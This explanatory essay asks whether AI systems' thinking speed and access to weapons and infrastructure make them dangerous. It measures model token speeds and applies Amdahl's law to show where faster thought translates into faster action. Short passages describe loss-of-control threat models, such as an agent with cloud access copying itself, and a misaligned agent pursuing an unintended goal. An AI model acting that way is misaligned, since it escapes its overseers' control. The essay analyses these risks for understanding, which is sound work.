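# Do the speed and power of AI systems make them dangerous?

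## What is the argument that speed and power make AI dangerous?

One common argument that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous rests on two properties of AI systems. They think much faster than people, and they control, or might come to control, things that many lives depend on, such as weapons, power grids and payment networks. The argument appears in philosophy books, magazine columns and essays by people who run AI companies. The usual reply is that governments, armies and large firms already control weapons and power grids, so neither property sets AI apart.

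Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, argued that both power and speed would make a superintelligence, an AI system with greater-than-human intelligence, dangerous. According to Torres, it would not need a robot body, because its "fingers or tentacles" would be any electronic device within reach, from laboratory equipment to nuclear warning systems. And because computers process information far faster than brains, it could act too fast for humans to control it.

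Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems think faster than people.
2. Because they think faster, they can act before people are able to respond.
3. They control weapons and critical infrastructure, or could gain control of them.
4. An actor with both advantages can do great harm.

So, the argument concludes, AI systems are dangerous. (Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger life or the economy: electricity, water, communications, transport, payments.)

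In short, the reply is that powerful humans already have such capabilities. A president can order a nuclear strike, and an electricity company can black out a city. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a catalogue of reasons to fear that AI could destroy humanity or its prospects, records a similar objection to a related argument about highly competent AI systems with bad goals. That argument seems to apply to corporations too, so anyone who relies on it has to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. A critic who makes this reply can accept all four premises and dispute only whether they identify anything special about AI.

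### Models, tokens and agents

Most of the AI systems that people now argue about have a language model at their core. A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text and that then produces text one token at a time. Tokens are the units the model reads and writes, and each is a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimates that a token averages about three quarters of an English word. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning in tokens before they answer, some of which the user never sees, so tokens per second can serve as a rough measure of how fast a model thinks.

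A model by itself only turns an input into an output. Developers enable it to act by connecting it to tools and letting it run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt as it works through tasks of many steps, and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight". Interaction includes creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating work to other agents. The difference between a model and an agent matters a good deal for premise 2, because an agent with a login to a water pump's control software may shut down the pump when asked about it, while a model by itself can only produce text.

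### Thinking speed, action speed and the pace of change

The word "speed" covers at least three different things in this debate, and people slide between them.

*Thinking speed* is how quickly a system completes a chain of reasoning, in clock time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence, as Pablo summarises the definition in *Speed superintelligence*, does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. The definition does not require deeper insight or better judgement. Bostrom distinguished this from two other kinds, according to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the book: a "quality" superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, and a "collective" one consists of many smaller minds working together.

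Bostrom's example was a whole brain emulation, a working simulation of a human brain on a computer. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reprints the passage. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem to such a mind to move in extreme slow motion. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could watch it sink towards the carpet for hours, and in the meantime order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A cup falling from hand height takes about half a second, so at 10,000 times the real figure is nearer an hour and a half. The picture survives the correction.)

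The reading guide also uses the example of finding a fact on the internet to show how a single fast mind differs from a crowd. One person working at ten times normal speed finds the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. For language models, the corresponding terms are serial speed, which is how fast a model produces tokens one after another for a single task, and throughput, which is how much work many copies do at the same time.

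*Action speed* is how quickly a system's decisions change something outside it. The teacup example shows that action speed can lag far behind thinking speed. The emulation has plenty of time to decide to catch the cup, but it can't do so without a hand. It can order a new cup almost at once, but if delivery takes a day, that day will feel like 27 years to the emulation.

Some versions of the argument go straight from fast thinking to fast effects. Scientific American quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagines a mind sped up about a million times, so that it lives through a year of thought in 31 seconds. By the time a person has finished thinking that something must be done, Yudkowsky says, "you have already lost". This is premise 2 in its simplest form, and it assumes that the machine's thoughts have had effects in the meantime.

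Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. It consists of millions of copies of one model, each more able than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, taking in information and generating actions at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the model works with, may limit this speed. His figures are not very consistent, since elsewhere in the essay he writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster" than people and that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Torres calculated that a simulated brain could complete an eight-year doctorate in less than five minutes, which again implies a speed advantage of close to a million. The advantage that premise 1 describes therefore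 ranges from ten to a million times human speed, depending on the source. The largest figures come from thought experiments about simulated brains rather than measurements of language models.

*Pace of change* is how quickly technology and society change as a result of AI. It describes the world as a whole rather than any one machine, and it supports a separate argument, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart make in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. To make choices that are better than random, people need time to notice a problem while it is small, understand it, and change course. If events move fast enough, people may have almost no chance to choose, and a future they had no part in choosing is likely to be bad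 by their own standards. Grace, Young and Hart compare this to stopping a car, which keeps moving while the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes do not help a driver who had no time to press them.

Grace, Young and Hart list four versions of the argument. Only one concerns AI systems that act much faster than the human activity they replace. The others concern new AI systems, new weapons and other technologies, or changes in society arriving faster than they used to. Someone can consistently believe that AI systems will act quickly while society changes slowly. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that presents AI as a "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect its large economic effects to take decades even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly. The opposite combination is also possible, since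 a system that took a month over every answer could transform an industry if the answers were good enough.

The four premises concern thinking speed and action speed. Evidence about how quickly AI is spreading through the economy bears on them only indirectly.

### Capability, access and authority

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they distinguish it from capability. On their account, people fear losing control over AI because they expect growing capability to give AI systems more power, and more power to lead to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep capable systems from gaining power, so they work on giving the systems safe aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

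That disagreement makes sense only if capability means what a system *could* do if it had the means. Access is having those means, such as accounts, machines, money, and weapons. Authority is permission to use that access without a person's approval. A system's power comes from its capability and access together, and its authority determines how freely it can use that power.

Specialists in AI risk draw similar distinctions. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) treat an AI system's capabilities as one factor in whether people could lose control of it, and the setting where people deploy it as another. Within the setting, they distinguish access (an internet connection, cloud computing, conversations with people) from permissions (being allowed to run code, start financial transactions or open accounts). They add criticality, the importance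 of what the system deals with. An agent with access to cloud computing might be able to start up new machines or copy itself elsewhere, which a customer service chatbot cannot do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) goes further and largely sets capabilities aside, arguing that they are too uncertain for policymakers to act on now. It bases its advice on deployment context, permissions and "affordances", roughly the tools and resources a system can use.

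Access and authority are easy to confuse because most people's jobs give them both. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an episode from the Cuban Missile Crisis in which the two were separate. In October 1962, American warships were dropping small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact and carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain had access to the torpedo but needed the political officer's consent to launch it. Both men consented to the launch, but Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the whole flotilla, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow.

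The people in charge of an AI system decide how much authority to give it. If a person must approve each action, there is a *human in the loop*. If the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt, there is a *human on the loop*. Speed makes both arrangements harder to maintain, because people need time to approve or interrupt an action.

Premise 3 contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI systems *control* weapons or infrastructure. This concerns the access and authority they have today, and one could check it by looking at what operators have installed. The second is that they *could gain control*, which depends on whether a system is capable of obtaining access that nobody meant to give it, for example by breaking into a computer or persuading an employee.

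### Fast without power, powerful without speed

Speed and access vary independently. Four familiar cases fill all the combinations:

| | Little access | Great access |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A chess engine | An automated trading system |
| **Slow** | A human chess player | A head of state with nuclear weapons |

A chess engine examines positions far faster than any person can, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute its dominance in chess to this speed. But the engine can only choose moves, so making it a thousand times faster would improve its chess without creating any new danger.

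The head of state thinks at the same speed as everyone else, as did the three officers on the submarine. Their destructive power came from the weapon and their place in a chain of command. Quick thinking added nothing to it, and if anything, the decision that mattered in 1962 was to wait.

An automated trading system is both fast and powerful. It makes decisions faster than a person can follow, and its orders move real money. Automated high-frequency trading is suspected of contributing to the Flash Crash of 2010, after which regulators introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that interrupt trading. A person playing chess raises no such concern, because they think slowly and their moves affect only the game.

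Evidence for one half of the argument is therefore not evidence for the other. A model that generates a record number of tokens per second may have little access to outside systems. If a utility puts an AI system in its control room, the system may still act slowly or need an engineer's approval. Access limits how much harm a system can do, while action speed limits how much time people have to stop it.

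### Error, aims and users

Premise 4 is about what an actor with both advantages *can* do. It doesn't establish that the actor will do harm, which could happen in three main ways.

One danger is error. AI systems make up facts, write faulty code and give bad advice, and Bengio and colleagues point out that such failures are riskier in agents because people have less opportunity to step in before the damage is done. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a military version, in which rival forces hand more and more of the fighting to machines until an accident can escalate into a war nobody wanted before humans can intervene.

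Harm can also come from the system's aims. An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that the people responsible for it did not intend. The standard laboratory examples involve no malice or rebellion. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go to that place" equally, and the agent had learned the wrong one. A machine also doesn't need to hate anyone to do harm. Torres gives the example of a bulldozer that wrecks a city because a shoe has wedged its throttle forward.

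The danger can also come from the user, because a system that works perfectly and follows instructions will follow a criminal's instructions too, unless something prevents it. Amodei treats this as a separate problem from the system's own aims. A country of geniuses with hostile goals would itself be the threat, but an obedient one would amount to a country of mercenaries, and the threat would be the terrorist or dictator who hired them.

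The reply about powerful humans is stronger for some routes to harm than for others. It fits best when the danger comes from the user, because a dictator with a fast and capable AI system is still a powerful human. AI Impacts lists the objection that an argument of this kind applies to anything that empowers people. Errors are familiar too, since armies and power companies make mistakes without AI. A misaligned system is harder to fit into the comparison, because a person or institution no longer makes the decisions.

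## How much faster than people do AI systems think?

In the best-known comparison of their speeds, machines are ten million times faster than brains. The figure comes from *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom compared the peak firing rate of a neuron, about 200 times a second, with the clock speed of a computer processor, about two billion cycles a second. Bostrom sensibly inferred from the neuron's slowness that anything a brain does in under a second can involve at most a hundred or so steps in sequence, so the brain has to rely on huge numbers of neurons working side by side.

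People who use the ten-million-to-one figure to explain the dangers of AI sometimes show a slow-motion film of passengers standing almost still on a railway platform, and ask the viewer to imagine machines that see us this way. At that ratio, a second of our time would be nearly four months of theirs. The camera reportedly shot 1,300 frames a second and the film plays at 50, so the scene is slowed only about 26 times. At ten million to one, two minutes of film would cover twelve millionths of a second, and nobody would move. Slowing the scene 26 times illustrates a difference in speed well enough, but the ten-million figure doesn't match how language models run.

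### From clock ticks to tokens

A processor's clock speed doesn't measure how fast an AI thinks, because one tick is too short to complete even a useful part of a thought. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil worked out how long a language model needs for each token. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in AI. Erdil wrote when Nvidia's H100 was the newest GPU for machine learning, and he took his timings from its predecessor, the A100.

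Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. The A100 chip ticks about 1.4 billion times a second, but it takes about 30 ticks to fetch a number from its nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. Including setup time, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication big enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.

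A model also has to do these multiplications in order. It consists of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before, so no layer can start until the previous one has finished. Erdil assumed about 100 layers with two unavoidable multiplications in each:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second

The next token takes another 20 milliseconds, because the model can't compute a token until it has all the earlier ones. The chip can handle requests from many users in that time, which raises its throughput but doesn't make any user's answer arrive sooner.

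Erdil also compared the brain and the chip on raw arithmetic. By one common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about as many as an H100, but it uses 20 watts to the H100's 700. A language model of the time needed between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, so hardware with the brain's capacity could in principle produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the day thought faster than people. He suggested that anyone who wanted to say AI had overtaken human thought in speed would do better to compare the total arithmetic of all the world's AI systems with that of all eight billion human brains, which is a comparison of throughput.

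Erdil's conclusion is stronger than his numbers support. Fifty tokens a second is about 37 words a second, which is faster than anyone talks. In the discussion under the post, he put the gap between a model and a fast typist at about 20 to 1. He did establish that the clock ratio is useless as a guide to how much faster computers think. He pointed out that computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people but write text only about twenty times faster, on chips with the same clock speed.

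### What limits the speed of a model

Erdil's 20 milliseconds was an economic limit more than a physical one. His 100 microseconds is the time for a multiplication that makes good use of an expensive chip, and an operator who is willing to waste some of the chip's capacity can go faster. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, published in 2025, is an attempt to calculate how much faster, and at what price. (Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI.) It divides the time a model spends on each token into four parts:

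- arithmetic, the additions and multiplications themselves;
- memory, the time it takes to bring the model's numbers from the chip's main memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic;
- network, the time it takes to move data between chips, which depends on how much there is to move;
- latency, the fixed delay in starting an operation or an exchange between chips, however small it is.

The limit set by memory speed alone is close to Erdil's figure. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model that filled the chip and had to be read in full for each token could produce at most about 42 tokens a second. Spreading the model over many chips gives each chip less to read, but the chips then have to combine their results at every layer, which adds latency. On one of Nvidia's H100 machines, a standard method of combining results takes 30 microseconds even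 when the result is a single byte. If a model needed 200 such exchanges for each pass, they would take six milliseconds, limiting the model to at most about 170 passes a second even if its arithmetic took no time.

Epoch AI calculates that without these fixed delays an operator could quadruple a model's speed for every doubling of the cost per token, and keep doing so indefinitely. With them, speed follows two rough rules. It falls with the square root of the model's size, measured in parameters (the numbers that the model learns in training), and it rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, which is how much data the chip can read from its memory each second:

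speed ∝ (memory bandwidth)<sup>1/3</sup> ÷ (number of parameters)<sup>1/2</sup>

A model four times as large therefore runs at half the speed, and memory has to become eight times as fast to restore the original speed. The rules are order-of-magnitude guides for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models now use only some of their parameters at a time, so they run faster than their total size suggests.

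The rules help explain why better chips haven't made models faster every year. Developers can use better hardware to run models faster or to run larger ones, and they have often chosen larger ones. Software can also increase speed. In speculative decoding, a quick method predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI found that this can double a large model's speed without raising the cost or making the answers worse.

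### Current speeds

Standard speeds have hardly changed since Erdil wrote. SemiAnalysis, a chip analysis firm, measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at a steady 40 or so tokens a second in *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*. But customers can now pay for faster output. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of the same model. It ran at the promised 2.5 times the normal speed at first, then slowed to about 70 tokens a second. In April 2026, 80% of SemiAnalysis' own spending on AI went on this mode. When the next version of Opus came out without a fast mode, many of the firm's engineers kept using the older, less capable model because it was faster. OpenAI also offers a fast mode, which runs up to 2.5 times as fast as standard and costs twice as much for the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its developer guide *Fast mode*.

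A much bigger jump came on 13 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that produces up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the standard rate, which puts the standard rate at about 54, almost exactly Erdil's figure. Ultrafast ran on hardware from Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer and builds fast memory into the chip. At 750 tokens a second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds. If Sol had the 200 multiplications of Erdil's example and made one pass per token, each multiplication would have to take less than seven microseconds, compared with the 100 he allowed.

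OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of speed used to require a smaller or more specialised model. The chipmaker Cerebras says in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) that Sol loses no quality at the higher speed. Large open models can run this fast as well. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 981 tokens a second. That was 23 times the median for companies offering the same model, and 6.7 times the speed of the fastest of them using GPUs.

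GPUs have since narrowed the gap. In October, Nvidia's Harris (2026) described in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* an Ultrafast mode that runs OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times its standard speed. By mid-November the mode had reached individual subscribers. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI's $200 plan includes it for GPT-6.2 Sol, and the $500 plan includes it for both Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

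People talk at about 2.5 words a second, which gives a rough human baseline. A token is about three quarters of a word, so Ultrafast's 750 tokens a second come to about 560 words a second, or 225 times the speed of speech.

| Model and mode | Tokens a second | Words a second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | about 40 | 30 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 40 | 16 |
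| Claude Opus 4.6, fast | about 70 | 53 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 560 | 225 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 740 | 290 |

These are all serial speeds. The standard modes are near the bottom of Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed, and the fastest modes already exceed it. So premise 1 is true for text, where AI systems are between ten and a few hundred times faster than people. The clock-speed comparison overstates even Ultrafast's advantage by a factor of more than 40,000.

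Nothing suggests that present speeds are close to a limit. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, starts from a smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, that ran on Cerebras hardware at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in a second and a half. It lists ways to go faster: shorter reasoning, slimmed-down models, programming languages that take fewer tokens to write, chips that run hotter with stronger cooling, and chips with one model's parameters permanently wired in. The essay's guess is that engineers might cut the same task to 10 milliseconds by combining all of these, which is about the time a virtual-reality headset has to draw each new view. Some of the saving would come from writing fewer tokens rather than writing them faster. Even if all of it came from writing faster, the model would run at tens of thousands of times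 the pace of speech, well short of ten million times.

The discussion under Erdil's post touches on whether any machine could get near the ten million figure. An engineer who works on AI chips considered a design in which every connection in a model has its own multiplying circuit, much as every synapse in the brain has its own bit of tissue. The engineer calculated that such a machine could run about a million times faster than a brain, but that a model with 175 billion parameters would need some 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil doubted this, arguing that a single chip of this kind with the brain's capacity would cover about two square kilometres. Because no signal can cross it faster than light, its clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer replied that one would use thousands of smaller chips joined by optical links. They did not settle the disagreement,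 and both treated the machine as something nobody has built.

### Why words are a poor measure of thought

The ratio of 225 depends on using speech to measure human speed. Erdil's fast typist types about one word a second, which would make Ultrafast 560 times faster than a person. Most adults silently read about four words a second, which would lower the ratio to 140. Speaking, typing and reading all involve words, but none of them is the same as thinking.

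In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister tried to find a more general measure by estimating how many bits of information human behaviour carries per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A very good typist hits about ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Zheng and Meister got similar results for talking, for playing fast video games, and for memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold. The senses take in roughly a billion bits a second.

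A token is about four characters long, so the same calculation for a language model gives about four bits per token, or about 3,000 bits a second for Ultrafast. That is 300 times the human rate. This is close to the previous result, as expected, because both calculations count text.

But Zheng and Meister's ten bits a second is the rate at which people produce choices. It doesn't measure the processing between the billion bits that arrive each second and the ten that leave, which includes much of what anyone would call thinking. A chess master who glances at a position with 30 legal moves and plays one has produced about five bits. Choosing that move draws on decades of practice, and the master may not have put any of the thinking into words.

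Models often write a lot on the way to a short answer. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem that an expert solves on sight in five seconds. The reasoning takes about a minute and a half at Sol's standard rate and nearly seven seconds on Ultrafast. The expert is faster in both cases, even though the model can produce words up to 225 times faster than anyone can speak them.

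Erdil noted that a model with fewer layers will write faster but worse, so a token rate means little without knowing how good the tokens are. He also offered the chess programs of 1997 as a counterexample to a commenter's claim that AI does any task it can manage far faster than people. On an ordinary home computer, those programs needed orders of magnitude more time to think than the best humans did to play as well. IBM's Deep Blue matched Garry Kasparov at normal speed that year because it ran on a supercomputer.

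### Whole tasks

A fairer test is how long it takes to finish a job to a given standard. By this measure, a model can get faster by taking fewer steps, even if it produces tokens no more quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an example from OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6% with a simulated time of about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% with a simulated time of about 75 minutes. Forty minutes is a long time for a model that writes 40 words a second, but some of it may be spent waiting for other software to respond.

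Two large projects from 2026 show how fast AI systems can be under good conditions. One involved Bun, a program that runs code written in JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude converted about 535,000 lines from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. A programmer who converted 500 lines every working day, which is a good pace, would need more than four years.

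At ten tokens a line, the original program is a little over five million tokens long. A single copy of a model, writing at 54 tokens a second without a break, could produce that much text in about 28 hours, and Ultrafast could do it in two. Most of the 11 days must have gone on something other than writing out the final version once, such as reading the old code, working out what it did, running tests and fixing what broke. Higher throughput can also shorten a conversion like this, even if each copy's serial speed stays the same, because different copies of a model can work on different files at the same time.

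The other project, which also took 11 days, produced the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. The theorem states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, in an argument that very few people can follow. Anthropic published the computer-checkable version in September 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) explains that dozens of agents wrote it under the direction of one researcher. For comparison, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a human-led project with a similar aim in 2024, with funding for five years.

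Five years is about 166 times as long as 11 days, but much of that difference came from running many agents at once. If there were 40 agents, for example, they did 440 agent-days of work, which would have taken a single agent more than a year. The agents could share the work because a proof breaks into lemmas, smaller results that support the main one. Once somebody has stated a lemma exactly, one agent can prove it while another builds on it. Few arguments are so easy to divide, and when each step depends on the result of the last, the other 39 agents would be idle most of the time.

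Both projects also had a quick way to find mistakes. The old version of Bun showed what the new one was supposed to do, and a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Agents could correct their mistakes early, so producing attempts faster also meant finishing the job faster.

Much professional work has no such check, and AI systems have a weaker record on it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and struggled to identify the important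 findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

That last fault seriously limits the benefit of speed, because a model that can't tell its own weaker draft from a better one gains little from having time to write a hundred more. Keverenge reports a related problem, that some early users of GPT-6.2 saw the models get stuck in unproductive loops and abandon jobs half-finished, and that in one case days of attempted improvements left a piece of software performing worse than before. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had changed the models substantially in the last three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed the changes. A model's speed advantage on a task can only be measured if the model can finish the task properly. When a person has to check the result and redo part of it, the total time includes that person's work.

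## When does faster thinking lead to faster action?

Faster thinking shortens only the parts of a job that consist of thinking. Bostrom's emulation, for example, still has to wait for its new teacup. The time saved on the whole job depends on how much of the job was thinking.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers met this problem when they began building machines with many processors. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The formula that now carries his name works for any task with one part that gets faster and another that doesn't:

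S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent thinking, *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole task becomes. If the original time is 1, thinking now takes *p*/*s* instead of *p*, and everything else still takes 1 − *p*. The new time is therefore (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and S is 1 divided by that sum.

Suppose thought becomes 100 times faster. The shares of thinking in these three cases are round numbers, picked for illustration:

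- A new drug takes ten years, half of it spent on design, planning and analysis and half on trials in patients (*p* = 0.5). The five years of thinking shrink to 18 days, but the trials still take five years. The whole project goes about 2 times faster.
- An engineering team spends two years on a new pump, with a tenth of the time going on making and testing prototypes (*p* = 0.9). The thinking shrinks to about a week and the workshop still needs ten. The project goes about 9 times faster.
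- A programming job takes 1,000 hours, and all but one of them are thinking (*p* = 0.999). It now takes 11 hours, so it goes about 91 times faster.

| Task | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug (*p* = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pump (*p* = 0.9) | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Program (*p* = 0.999) | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

S cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however fast the thinking gets. For the drug, speeding up the thinking ten million times instead of a hundred times saves 18 days out of five years. So the difference between machines thinking hundreds and millions of times faster than people matters only when a task consists almost entirely of thinking.

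Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives an example from chip design, where AI agents can now draft the code that describes a circuit. Making drafting 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster, which by Amdahl's formula means that drafting took a fifth of the total time. The rest is mostly checking, which is slow because a small edit to the code can change the timing of signals all over the chip. Software vendors advertise speed-ups of up to 50 times for selected steps, but Wang points out that these figures don't measure how much sooner anyone receives a chip. Faster drafting can even reduce the number of good changes that get through, because a queue builds up if agents produce more variants than the engineers and their testing machines can examine.

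The formula assumes a fixed task, but people often respond to a faster tool by attempting more. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to teams of AI agents, credits this point to the computer scientist John Gustafson. On a task that is mostly new, extra agents have to wait for a person's judgement, but on routine work they can complete many more jobs in the same time. A drug company that can't finish one trial any sooner could design fifty and run them side by side.

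### Machines, experiments and people

Some delays are mechanical, so faster thinking can't remove them. A moving object's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a robot arm that moves 100 times faster carries 10,000 times the energy. Its motor also has a hundredth of the time to supply that energy, so it needs a million times the power. An arm that normally accelerates at one metre per second per second would have to accelerate at 10,000, about a thousand times the pull of gravity, and would probably tear itself apart. An AI system that takes over existing drones or factory robots can therefore move them only at roughly the speed their makers designed them for.

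Signals also have a speed limit, though a much higher one. Light takes at least 0.13 seconds to travel the distance around the Earth, and OpenAI's fastest mode could write about 100 tokens in that time.

Experiments are harder to generalise about, because some of the waiting is avoidable. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, reviewed reports of AI speeding up biomedical research. They estimated that the AI of the time made research about 2 times faster, and thought future systems might make mental tasks 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster. One protein-engineering project that might have taken six to twelve months took six, including shipping delays. The people who ran it thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to a week or two, so the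 speed of the proteins themselves accounted for little of the six months.

But cells grow and diseases progress at their own pace. Suppose a project is 45% mental work, 45% laboratory work and 10% waiting for biology. Even with the full 100-fold and 25-fold gains, it would go only about 8 times faster, and no improvement in the first two parts could make it more than 10 times faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments, though they found it plausible for writing and reviewing papers. The sample was small, and the researchers were judging systems that did not exist yet.

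Waiting for results slows AI research too, even though its experiments run on computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that full automation could make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if research effort kept producing improvements at the estimated rate and no other bottleneck appeared. Computing power could be that bottleneck. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not set off an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

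Other people also slow a fast mind down, because it has to persuade, pay or wait for them. Paying more can move a customer up the queue or get a package delivered overnight, but a planning committee still meets once a month. All eight of the biomedical researchers said the time their colleagues take to adopt new tools was a critical bottleneck.

### Writing code and shipping it

Programming looks like the third case in the table, a task made almost entirely of thought. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested how far gains in writing code carry through to finished software. They combined public records of the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing and managing code, with Microsoft's data on which AI tools those developers used.

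The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that work on a task alone. Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who didn't. They used the second developer's record from a year earlier because, by the time of the comparison, many people were using AI without leaving any public trace. The figures below add up the effects of all three generations, each measured 21 to 30 weeks after a developer started using the tool.

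| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. The commit figure includes agents that work alone, which can't publish releases. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases. The 17-fold rise in lines of code probably overstates the gain from the tools, because AI tends to write wordier code than people do.

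Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they get busier, which would make any tool seem to increase their output. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. They found no lasting effect for one and a rise in commits of about 23% for the other, far less than the 109% rise for agents that work alongside a developer.

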